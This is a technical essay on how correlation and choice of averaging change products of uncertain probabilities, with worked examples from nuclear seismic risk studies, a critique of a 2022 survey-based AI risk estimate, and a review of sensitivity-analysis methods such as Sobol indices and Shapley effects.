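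Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover devised a method that works with distributions of any shape. The analyst first draws all the values for each factor separately, then reorders the lists so that high values of one factor tend to fall in the same run as high values of another. Reordering leaves each factor's own distribution unchanged. Suppose two factors each have the draws 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The product of their means is 0.16. Pairing the draws lowest with lowest gives a mean product of 0.18, while pairing lowest with highest gives 0.14.

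To give the factors an intermediate correlation, the computer generates correlated normal draws, then puts each factor's values in the same rank order as its normal draws. The analyst specifies a rank correlation, which measures how closely the orders of two lists agree and ignores the distances between values. Rank correlation suits very lopsided distributions, where a few huge values can dominate an ordinary correlation.

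A copula is a more general way to describe how factors vary together. It is a joint distribution for the factors' percentiles, and the analyst can combine it with any distribution for each factor. With a Gaussian copula, the computer draws correlated normal values, converts each one to its percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the corresponding factor's distribution.

A weakness of the Gaussian copula is that the most extreme values of different factors seldom coincide, although the mean of a product can depend on draws in which several factors with wide distributions are all extremely high. With a correlation of 0.5, if one factor is in its top 5%, the other has about a 24% chance of being in its top 5% too. The chance falls to 13% for the top 1% and to about 5% for the top 0.1%. For any correlation below 1, it approaches zero further into the tail. With some other copulas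 it doesn't. For a t copula with the same correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, the chance never falls below about 25%.

Choosing between copulas requires data on joint extremes, which analysts of unprecedented events don't have. This lack of data matters somewhat less when the factors have an upper limit. A probability with a mean of 60% can't exceed 1.7 times its mean, so its far tail has less influence than that of a failure rate with an error factor of 50.

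### Asking experts for correlations

An analyst without data can ask an expert, "If you learned that the first factor was 0.9, how likely would it be that the second was also 0.9?" In the two-value chain, an answer of 50% means no correlation, 75% means a correlation of 0.5, and 55% means a correlation of 0.1.

The seemingly small difference between 50% and 55% can double the result. If one hidden question lies behind all six factors, a correlation of 0.1 raises the mean product from 1.6% to 3.2%. Probably no one can reliably tell 50% from 55% by introspection, so an expert's unaided judgement can easily leave the result uncertain by a factor of two.

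Six factors have 15 pairwise correlations, and not every set of 15 values is possible. For instance, if one factor has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. Building each factor from named common variables plus some independent variation of its own avoids this problem, because it always produces a possible set of correlations.

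An analyst can use a survey, such as one on AI risk, to measure whether people who give high answers to one question also give high answers to the next. This is still indirect evidence, because disagreement between people isn't the same as one person's uncertainty.

### When nobody knows the correlation

Sometimes an analyst has a distribution for each factor but doesn't know how the factors vary together. She can still calculate the highest and lowest results that any dependence between them would allow. Scott Ferson and other risk analysts developed this approach, called probability bounds analysis. It produces an upper and a lower curve, and the true distribution of the result must lie between them. The curves are calculated with the same kind of inequality that gave the range of 40% to 90% for the joint probability of six 90% events.

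In the two-value chain, the mean product can be anywhere from 0.073% to 26.6%, depending only on how the factors vary together. It is highest when all six factors are high or low together, and lowest when exactly three factors are 0.9 in every draw. In the lowest case, each factor can still be 0.9 half the time, but the product is the same in every draw.

Some forms of dependence can be worse than full correlation, depending on the question. The product is at least 5.9% when five or six factors are 0.9, which has a probability of 11% with separate coins and 50% with one coin. But the probability could be as high as 60%, if exactly five factors were 0.9 in 60% of draws, with each factor equally often the low one, and all six were 0.1 in the rest. An analyst who tried only independence and full correlation would miss this case.

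Bounds as wide as 0.073% to 26.6% rarely settle a decision, but the analyst usually knows something about the direction of the dependence. If she is confident that each common influence moves all the factors the same way, and that the factors are otherwise independent, the mean of the product is lowest under full independence, and the range narrows to 1.6% to 26.6%.

### Earthquakes and the choice of extremes

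Analysts often choose between independence and full correlation because both are easy to calculate, and hope that one of them is the cautious choice. Whether it is cautious depends on whether the accident requires all the parts to fail or only one. Take two components that each have a 10% chance of failing in an earthquake. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1% and the chance that at least one fails is 19%. If they are fully correlated, both chances are 10%. Correlation makes a joint failure more likely but makes at least one failure less likely, because

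P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Earthquake studies constantly face this problem because an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. According to Korlapati and colleagues, analysts traditionally sort similar components into families, assume that a whole family fails when its weakest member does, and treat separate families as independent. Industry guidance recommends a correlation of 1 for identical redundant equipment and 0 for everything else. The NRC commissioned research on this because many experts had long thought the method could be improved but had not agreed on how.

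Korlapati and colleagues applied partial correlation to two families of equipment in which one failure is enough to cause a problem. They measured the equipment's strength as the ground acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), at which it has a 50% chance of failing.

| Equipment | Strength with full correlation | Strength with partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two motor control centres | 1.22 g | 1.13 g |
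| Steam generator supports | 1.35 g | 1.23 g |

Assuming full correlation overstated the strength of the first family by about 8% and that of the second, the steam generator supports, by about 10%. The error was larger for the supports because their two weakest parts were almost equally strong, at 1.35 g and 1.36 g. When one part is much weaker than the others, it nearly always fails first, so correlation has little effect. In a separate test with two components, the combined result moved towards that of the weaker one as the engineers made the other stronger.

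These changes in strength are modest, and the paper doesn't calculate how much they change the whole plant's accident risk. It does show that the traditional assumption isn't cautious for this kind of equipment. For the two tanks, where the system fails only if both do, assuming full correlation would have been the cautious choice.

### When correlation hardly matters

The covariance formula implies that correlation has little effect when the factors' distributions are narrow. If six factors each had a beta distribution with α = 40 and β = 60 and were perfectly correlated, the mean product would be only 24% higher than if they were independent. With α = 4 and β = 6, which triples the standard deviation, it would be about four times as high as with independence.

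Correlation also matters fairly little when only one factor in the chain is very uncertain, because the covariance of two factors can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. It matters little for a factor close to certainty, too. Carlsmith's 95% for his last premise can't rise by more than about a twentieth of its value, so even a strong correlation with the other premises would barely change the product. His middling probabilities could rise much more, so his warning that his simulation missed some correlations matters.

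In a model with many routes to disaster, shared uncertainty may affect only a few of them. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that including shared uncertainty raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample reactor models. Analysts help keep the effect small by using a plant's own data for important equipment, so fewer parts share the same estimate, and by modeling common-cause failures, which tend to add more to the risk than shared uncertainty does.

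If a fraction f of the calculated risk comes from pairs of identical parts, shared uncertainty raises the total by f × (exp(σ²) − 1). To keep the increase below 10%, EPRI suggests keeping the contribution from such pairs below about 18% of the risk for an error factor of 3, 8% for 5, and 2% for 10. The formula gives slightly stricter limits for the last two, about 6% and 1.6%. The Korean valve pairs would exceed any such limit, because they contributed nearly all of that accident's frequency and had an enormous error factor.

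Correlation between alternative routes does not change the mean of their sum, since E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y] whether or not X and Y are independent, but it does change the spread. If ten sources of accidents have the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of their total is √10 times that of one source when they are independent, and ten times when they are fully correlated. Correlation also makes it harder to say how much of the spread is due to each source.

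## Turning a spread of AI risk estimates into one probability

In 2022 a health economist who writes online as Froolow surveyed 42 people on a version of Carlsmith's chain and ran a simulation on their answers. His essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, takes its title and method from "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox". Its headline estimate was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, although nearly everyone in the survey had put the risk higher. The survey is now a poor guide to what people think about AI, but it is still useful for testing ways to combine estimates, because the same answers can produce anything from 1.6% to 23% depending on the method.

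### The survey and the simulation

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if people invent AGI, and offered prizes for arguments that would persuade it to change that estimate. It gave 3% as an example of a major change.

Froolow left out Carlsmith's first premise and 2070 deadline because the contest asked about worlds in which AGI exists. Froolow also added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately tells an AGI to do something catastrophic. The respondents came from three websites whose readers tend to be interested in AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

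| If people invent AGI | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
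| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer for the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Apart from the products, these figures are geometric means of odds. Calculating one means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n answers, and converting the result back to a probability. Answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99% have an ordinary average of 83%, but their geometric mean of odds is 99%. The step from 99% to 99.99% counts as a large one because it raises the odds about a hundredfold. The method doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Froolow changed those to 1% and 99%.

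Froolow then made 5,000 synthetic estimates by taking each of the six factors from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying them together. About half of the estimates were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 was 9.65%, and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

### Low factors and high factors

Froolow explains the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% by pointing out that a high factor can't make up for a low one. Six factors of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product drops to 0.8%. Raising another from 60% to 100%, the highest possible probability, brings the product back only to 1.3%. To offset the low factor completely, that other factor would have to be 360%.

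This is correct about ratios, and it explains why so many of the synthetic estimates are low. But it doesn't lower the arithmetic mean. If the factors are independent, the mean of the products still equals the product of the means, because a few large products offset the many small ones, as in the two-value chain.

The same rule holds for the survey. At a reader's request, Froolow multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions and got 9.74%, close to the simulation's 9.65%. Missing answers and random sampling may explain the small difference. The essay's fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore has two parts, both due to the choice of average. Replacing the geometric mean of odds with the arithmetic mean for each question lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 9.7%. Switching back to the geometric mean of odds to average the final products lowers it to 1.6%.

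### One event and many possible worlds

Froolow describes the 5,000 products as worlds we might be living in, about half of which have a risk below 3%. If that description is right, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean of the products, by the law of total probability.

One reader illustrated this with coin tosses. You toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you next toss a coin with a 99% chance of heads, and if it lands tails, one with a 1% chance. The chance that the second toss is heads is 50%. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%, which can't be right because the same calculation gives 9.9% for tails, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

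The essay used the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities, which gives the right answer in this example. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so their geometric mean is 1 to 1, or 50%. But this works only because the two cases are symmetrical. In a second example from the same reader, you win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you should expect to gain $5 by playing. Someone who believed the 9% would expect to lose $11 and would refuse to play.

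The 1.6% is also inconsistent with the simulation it came from. In Froolow's results, 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%. The overall probability must therefore be at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

Froolow answered such objections by saying that the respondents were wrong to give single numbers for uncertain quantities. That would be a good reply if they had reported medians or most likely values. But a person who says that a step has a 60% chance may already have averaged over the ways it could turn out, which would leave nothing to correct. The comparison with aliens doesn't help either, because the AI chain uses each probability once instead of once for every star.

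### Pooling forecasters

The geometric mean of odds is better justified when the numbers are the opinions of different forecasters. Jaime Sevilla, who has compared ways of combining forecasts, recommends it as the default. He cites two large evaluations in which it did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. He also argues that it handles extreme forecasts well, and that no other method makes a group respond to evidence as a single Bayesian would.

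When forecasters agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, the geometric mean of their odds changes as a single Bayesian's odds would. Suppose two forecasters give an event a 1% and a 50% chance, then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each multiplies their odds by ten, which raises their probabilities to 9% and 91%. The geometric mean of their odds also rises tenfold, from about 1:10 to about 1:1. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 25.5% to 50%, but a single Bayesian who started at 25.5% would move to 77%.

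The arithmetic mean goes wrong here because it still gives each forecaster half the weight after the evidence arrives. The second forecaster thought the evidence much more likely than the first did, so seeing it is a reason to trust the second more. Updating the weights along with the forecasts gives exactly 77%. One should treat two rival models this way when only one can be right, and Sevilla himself recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

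The choice therefore depends on the inputs. Forecasters who each know something different should probably influence the result more when they are confident, and the geometric mean of odds does that. The two evaluations are evidence for it, but they could only use questions whose answers had become known, which excludes any question about the end of humanity.

None of this supports 1.6%, because a synthetic estimate may combine an optimist's answer on alignment with a pessimist's answer on disempowerment, giving a product that neither would accept. If the aim is to pool the views of 42 forecasters, the obvious inputs are their 42 direct answers to the question about the whole risk. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 23.2%, which is higher than the Future Fund's own estimate.

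The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to a few answers near zero. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow dropped the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, and the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Some of the low answers may have been well reasoned, but others may have come from people who spent little time on the survey. Because synthetic estimates reuse each answer many times, one careless respondent can affect a large share of them.

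### Whole people and synthetic ones

Picking each factor from a different person also assumes that people's answers about one factor are unrelated to their answers about the others. Froolow admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

One reader made up two forecasters to show how much this could matter. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, so her overall risk is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 94%. If you think one of them is right but have no idea which, the risk is the average of the two totals, 47%. The reader contrasted this with 0.4%, the geometric mean of odds of the same two totals, which they treated as roughly what mixing the forecasters' answers would give.

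Changing the type of average and mixing the answers have separate effects. Mixing means tossing a coin at each step to choose Aida's number or Bjorn's. The products then have an arithmetic mean of 2.6% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.1%. At another reader's request, Froolow also ran the whole-person calculation on the survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers.

| Method | Survey, geometric mean of odds | Survey, arithmetic mean | Aida and Bjorn, geometric mean of odds | Aida and Bjorn, arithmetic mean |
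|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% | 20.6% | 2.6% |
| Multiply mixed answers, then average | 1.6% | 9.65% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then average | 2.3% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 47% |

The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and Froolow concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%, which he thought tolerable when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. But the geometric mean of odds is a poor test for correlation. An ordinary geometric mean of a product doesn't change with correlation, because it averages logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts vary together. For small probabilities, the geometric mean of odds is almost the same as the ordinary geometric mean. The arithmetic mean does change with correlation,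 and it nearly doubled, from 9.65% to 17.3%.

Part of that increase could arise because some respondents skipped questions. The simulation draws only from actual answers, but a spreadsheet that ignores blanks when multiplying a person's answers effectively treats each blank as 100%, which makes the product too high. With only 42 people, chance could also move the 17.3% by several percentage points.

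Other evidence, however, suggests that people's answers are correlated. Froolow reported that five respondents gave one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If these 19 low answers, out of roughly 250, had been scattered at random, about 0.3 people would be expected to have three or more, but three people did. Froolow's table of correlations between the questions also shows more correlations than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment step. Froolow judged them too weak to change the overall pattern. That is probably true of the large number of low products, but not of the arithmetic mean, which a few respondents with high answers throughout can raise a lot.

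### Knowledge or temperament

Whether to keep the correlation depends on where it comes from. Aida might give low numbers at several steps because she thinks AI will develop slowly, with plenty of warning and many chances to fix mistakes. If she is right about one step, she is probably right about the others, so mixing her answers with Bjorn's would discard a real correlation. As with the single coin that set all six factors, each step that happens is evidence about the rest. If the first step happens, Bjorn's weight should rise from 50% to 91%, and revising it after every step gives a probability of 47% for the whole chain.

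Alternatively, Aida may be a cheerful person who gives low numbers to anything unpleasant. Her answers would still be correlated, but because of her temperament rather than anything about AI. The best argument for mixing is that it stops one person's temperament from affecting all six factors of an estimate, but it doesn't remove the bias. Half of the factors in the mixed estimates still come from Aida, and if her numbers are too low, so are the averages for every step. It would be better to check how her past forecasts turned out and correct for that.

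Conditional questions create another problem for mixing. Someone who thinks alignment will probably be easy has to answer the later questions by imagining that it turned out to be hard. They might conclude that they had badly misjudged AI, and so give a high chance of disempowerment. That answer depends on their low probability that alignment is hard. A synthetic estimate could pair it with someone else's high probability that alignment is hard, making a combination that no respondent believes.

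We can't tell from the survey how much of the correlation comes from knowledge. People who read the same websites have heard many of the same arguments, which could be insights or mistakes. An analyst who uses the step-by-step answers should therefore probably report both arithmetic means, 9.7% and 17.3%, as the results of different assumptions. Neither is much below the Future Fund's 15%.

### Direct answers and products

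The respondents' direct answers averaged 23.2%, but multiplying each person's own six answers and pooling the products in the same way gives 2.3%, a tenth as much. Froolow considered the respondents quite consistent because the 23.2% was close to 18.7%, the product of the six average answers. That product does not come from any one person's answers, so it can't show whether individuals were consistent.

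The treatment of zeros exaggerates the gap. Each answer of 0% counted as 1%, so a respondent who gave 0% for the whole risk ended up at 1%, while one who gave 0% at three steps ended up at one in a million or less. In a group of 42, replacing one respondent's 1% with one in a million lowers the geometric mean of odds by about a fifth. A few such respondents could pull the 2.3% figure well below what most of the group would get from their own numbers.

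Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between what people think about the steps and about the whole. When answering directly, they may have considered other routes to catastrophe. They may have put the steps too low because they found it hard to imagine all the earlier ones happening, or the whole too high, as Bar-Hillel's bettors did. We can't tell which from the survey, so it doesn't show that 2.3% is more accurate than 23.2%.

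### Does the distribution matter more?

Froolow did not strongly defend the 1.6% figure in the comments, and said several times that the distribution mattered more than any summary of it. If half of the possible worlds have a risk below 3% and a few have a risk above 50%, a funder should want to know which kind we live in. It might be worth giving up a lot of AI's economic benefits for safety in a dangerous world, while lighter precautions might be enough in a safe one.

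Froolow compared this to buying a house in a neighbourhood where houses have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. You then learn that houses wired by a bad electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, while the rest have a 1% chance. Finding out who wired your house is now very useful, because you would sell or rewire a Smith house but do nothing about any other.

The advice is good, but a house faces the same unknown risk every year, so the spread also lowers the chance of ever having a fire. The AI chain has no repeated trials, so only the value of finding out the true risk applies to it.

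It is less clear whether the survey reveals anything like Smith's houses. Another reader imagined two respondents. One is certain that the outcome depends on a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or very hard, with a 99% chance. Both would answer 50%. Research could bring the second respondent close to certainty but couldn't reduce the first respondent's uncertainty. Because the survey asked only for single numbers, their answers are indistinguishable.

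The same overall risk can also be divided into worlds in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. All of these average 10%, but the share of worlds with a risk below 3% is zero in the first case, 50% in the second and 90% in the third. Froolow's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore depends on how the worlds are divided. The essay divides them by which respondent's answer the computer randomly picked, and a funder can't find out which respondent is right.

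A more useful division would separate the worlds by facts that someone could discover, such as whether safety tests on weaker systems still work on stronger ones. It would also separate what people can change from what they can't. If three-quarters of respondents say that alignment will almost certainly be too hard and a quarter say that it will be easy, they might be disagreeing about a fact of computer science, or about whether careless developers will be able to build AGI, which governments could influence. The survey answers would look the same in both cases, but a funder might give up on alignment in the first and pay for work on keeping AGI away from careless developers in the second.

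## Finding which factors drive the result

An analyst who wants to narrow a wide range of results has to decide which factor to study first. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input or assumption contributes to a result or to its spread. A Monte Carlo simulation alone shows how wide the range is, but not which inputs make it wide.

### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest method starts with every factor at its best guess. The analyst moves one factor to a low value and then to a high one, notes the two results, puts the factor back and goes on to the next. A tornado diagram shows the results as bars, one for each factor, with the longest at the top.

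In the two-value chain, moving one factor from 0.1 to 0.9 while the others stay at their mean of 0.5 raises the product from 0.3% to 2.8%. The product can reach 53%, but only when all six factors are high, so changing one factor at a time misses this. Testing every pair would take 15 tests, and the product would still reach only 5.1%.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) use geometry to explain the problem in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If three factors each have a range of length 1, their possible combinations form a cube. Moving one factor at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube. The equivalent share is 8% with six factors and 0.25% with ten. One of the untested corners is the case in which every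 factor is high, which contributes over half of the two-value chain's mean.

Testing one factor at a time works better for a probability chain than the volume argument implies. Moving a factor from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the product by nine whatever the other factors are, so the test gives the right ratio for each factor. It doesn't show how far the factors can move the result together, how likely each factor's low and high values are, or what happens when factors are correlated. In a model that adds several chains together, even the ratio for one factor can depend on the others.

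How far each input is moved also matters. A spider diagram plots the result against the percentage change in each input, and Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, object that equal percentage changes are rarely realistic. The diagram also can't distinguish the factors in a chain, because raising any of them by 10% raises the product by 10%, so all the lines coincide. Equal changes in percentage points are no better. Adding 10 points to Carlsmith's third premise (40%) raises his answer from 5.1% to 6.4%, while adding 10 to his second (80%) raises it only to 5.8%. The effects differ only because 40% is smaller than 80%, not because of how unsure he is of either premise.

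One-at-a-time analysis is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers published in 19 fields between 2012 and 2017. Of these, 34% changed one factor at a time and 41% used global methods, which vary all the inputs together. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or didn't make their method clear. One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for linear models, but no more than 8% of the models were clearly linear. Medical researchers often ran a full Monte Carlo simulation and then drew a tornado diagram as well, although they could have ranked the factors using the draws from the simulation.

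Kozlova and Yeomans found the same habit in 131 papers on real options analysis, a method of valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. They point out that one-at-a-time analysis misses joint effects even in a model as simple as quantity times price.

Both reviews come from advocates of global methods, and "false" is a strong word for an analysis that may still rank the factors correctly. But Saltelli and colleagues chose highly cited papers because they expected these to show good practice, so the average paper may well be worse.

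### Shares of the log-variance

For a chain of independent factors there is an exact way to divide up the spread. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add, so

Var(ln Y) = Var(ln X₁) + Var(ln X₂) + … + Var(ln Xₙ).

Each factor's share is its own log-variance divided by this total.

Suppose a chain has five lognormal factors. The logarithm of one has a standard deviation of 1, which means an error factor of about 5. The logarithms of the other four each have a standard deviation of 0.3, or an error factor of about 1.6. The total log-variance is 1² + 4 × 0.3² = 1.36. The wide factor contributes 1/1.36, or 74%, of this variance, and each narrow factor contributes 6.6%. The wide factor's standard deviation is about three times that of a narrow one, so its variance is about eleven times as large.

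The product has an error factor of 6.8. Knowing all four narrow factors exactly would reduce that only to 5.2, while knowing the wide one exactly would reduce it to 2.7.

These shares are reliable only if the spreads assigned to the factors are. If the analyst had given the wide factor a standard deviation of 0.5, its share would have been 41%. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on three environmental models, which simulated river flow, water quality and crop growth. The methods mostly agreed on which inputs mattered most, but all of them depended critically on the ranges chosen for the inputs. For a chain of judgements, time is therefore probably better spent on setting the width of each distribution than on choosing between methods.

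Analysts may also have a motive to choose narrow ranges. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's suggestion that modellers who get an inconveniently wide answer may adjust the input uncertainties until the answer looks better.

### Rank correlation

After running a simulation, an analyst can estimate each factor's importance by calculating the rank correlation between its draws and the resulting products. A factor with a rank correlation near 1 largely determines whether the product is high or low.

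In the five-factor example, the rank correlation with the product is 0.85 for the wide factor and 0.25 for each narrow one. Squaring these and scaling them to add up to 100% gives 75% and 6%, almost the same as the log-variance shares. This is because, when the factors are lognormal, the ordinary correlation between a factor's logarithm and the product's logarithm is the ratio of their standard deviations, and its square is the log-variance share. Rank correlations are similar because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the draws.

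Rank correlation works well only if raising a factor always moves the result in the same direction. A factor that gives high results at both extremes and low results in the middle could have a rank correlation of zero. This can't happen in a chain, where raising a factor never lowers the product. *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), a study of how nanoparticles form, warns that ranks can also understate a factor that acts mainly in combination with others. This weakness does apply to chains.

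### Variance-based indices

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure those combinations directly. Each factor has two. The first-order index is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned that factor's value:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if one knew every factor except that one:

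Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

For a product of independent factors, both follow from the ratio c of each factor's standard deviation to its mean. The mean of Xⱼ² is its squared mean times (1 + cⱼ²). Multiplying these together gives the mean of Y², and subtracting the square of Y's mean leaves

Var(Y) = E[Y]² × D, where D = (1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + cₙ²) − 1.

If someone knows only Xᵢ, her estimate of the product is Xᵢ times the means of the other factors, and the variance of that estimate is E[Y]² × cᵢ². If she knows everything else, the variance left over averages E[Y]² × cᵢ² times the (1 + cⱼ²) of all the other factors. Dividing by Var(Y) gives

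Sᵢ = cᵢ² / D and Tᵢ = cᵢ² × (product of 1 + cⱼ² over the other factors) / D.

The formulas match the breakdown of a product's variance in *Higher order Sobol' indices* (2013), which also concludes that the ratios c determine each factor's importance.

In the two-value chain, each factor has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so c² is 0.64 and D is 1.64⁶ − 1, or 18.5.

| Factor | Log-variance share | First-order index | Total index |
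|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six two-value factors | 17% | 3.5% | 41% |
| The wide factor in the five-factor chain | 74% | 59% | 85% |
| Each narrow factor in that chain | 6.6% | 3.3% | 12% |

The 3.5% is small because learning one factor of the two-value chain would move the analyst's estimate from 1.56% to either 2.8% or 0.3%, and both changes are small compared with the product's standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. The 41% is large because, when the other five factors are high, the same factor determines whether the product is 53% or 5.9%.

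The six first-order indices add up to 21%, so the other 79% of the variance comes from combinations of factors. The total indices add up to 247% because each combination counts once for every factor in it. Cho and Joseph (2026) explain in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that when inputs are independent, first-order indices can't add up to more than 100% and total indices can't add up to less. The sum of the total indices, here 2.47, is called the mean dimension. It is 1 for a model that only adds its inputs, and *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) treats products as the opposite extreme.

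An analyst can use the first-order index to choose which single factor to investigate, and the total index to decide which factors she can safely replace with a fixed number. If she saw only the first-order index of 3.5%, she might fix that factor at 0.5 to simplify the model, which would lower the highest possible product from 53% to 30%.

### How the scale changes the ranking

The Sobol indices above describe the variance of the probability, while the log-variance shares describe the variance of its logarithm, so the two can rank factors in opposite orders.

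Suppose factor A has a 90% chance of being 0.5 and a 10% chance of being 0.0005, and factor B is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. On the log scale, A accounts for 87% of the product's variance, because A's two values differ by a factor of 1,000 and B's differ by only a factor of 5. On the ordinary scale, A's first-order index is only 18% and B's is 74%. The size of A's drop matters much less on this scale, because the product is close to zero whether A falls to 0.005 or to 0.0005.

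The Drake model of Sandberg and colleagues is an extreme case. The origin-of-life factor accounts for over 90% of the variance in the logarithm of the result, but the lifetime of civilisations ranks first on the ordinary scale.

Both rankings are valid. An analyst who wants to know why experts' answers differ by many powers of ten should use the log scale. An analyst deciding how much to spend on preventing a single event needs the mean, which very low values hardly affect. If she used the log-scale ranking, she might study a factor that ranks high only because its value could be extremely low.

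Taking logarithms also hides interactions. In the nanoparticle study, where one result ranged over three orders of magnitude, the total indices became almost equal to the first-order ones after the change of scale. For a product of independent factors, they become exactly equal, because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), on a groundwater model, also notes that Sobol indices change when the result is put on a log scale, but says the indices should show similar trends on both scales. That may be reasonable for a result that varies by a modest factor, but the product of a long chain of probabilities can vary by many powers of ten.

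Some indices avoid the choice by comparing whole distributions instead of variances. The one in *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of scale. But such an index measures a statistical distance between distributions, which is harder to interpret than a percentage of the variance.

### Sharing out a correlation

When factors are correlated, the total variance can't be fully divided into shares for each factor. In the five-factor chain, suppose the logarithms of the wide factor and one narrow factor have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of their sum then gains a term equal to twice their covariance, 2 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.48, which raises the total log-variance from 1.36 to 1.84. This term is 26% of the new total and can't be assigned to either factor alone, because it would vanish if either one became certain.

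The Sobol indices no longer divide up the variance either. On the log scale, the first-order indices add up to 164% and the total indices to 36%. The correlated narrow factor has a first-order index of 66%, although its own variance is only 5% of the total, because its value reveals a lot about the wide factor. Its total index is 1.8%, because someone who already knew the wide factor would gain little from learning the narrow one.

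Shapley effects are one way to restore shares that add up to 100%. The statistician Art Owen adapted them from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a joint profit among partners. An analyst imagines learning the factors one after another and credits each with the additional variance it explains. Since the credit depends on the order, the analyst averages it over all possible orders.

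Here only the order of the two correlated factors matters. The wide factor explains 84% of the log-variance if it comes first and adds 20% if it comes second, for an average of 52%. The narrow factor explains 66% if it comes first and adds 2% if it comes second, for an average of 34%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives formulas for correlated sums that give the same answer.

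Critics object that this rewards factors for being correlated with something important. Iooss and Prieur themselves show that an input that isn't in the model can get a share. If the result depends on only one factor, an irrelevant quantity that has a correlation of 0.8 with that factor gets 32%. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Cho and Joseph give an example with two main inputs and a third whose coefficient is a thousandth of theirs. The third input still has a Shapley effect of 20% because it has a correlation of 0.9 with one of the main inputs.

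Herin and colleagues proposed a different rule, called proportional marginal effects. For two correlated factors, it divides what they explain together in proportion to what each adds when the other is known. In Cho and Joseph's example, the rule reduces the third input's share from 20% to 0.00005%.

| Factor | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
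| Wide factor | 84% | 20% | 52% | 78% |
| Narrow factor correlated with it | 66% | 1.8% | 34% | 7.0% |
| Each of the other three | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The 7% for the correlated narrow factor is closer to the factor's own effect on the product, while the 34% also includes a contribution from its correlation with the wide factor. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), which applies both measures to radiation doses from CT scans, favours using them together because a large gap between them suggests that an input's share comes from correlation.

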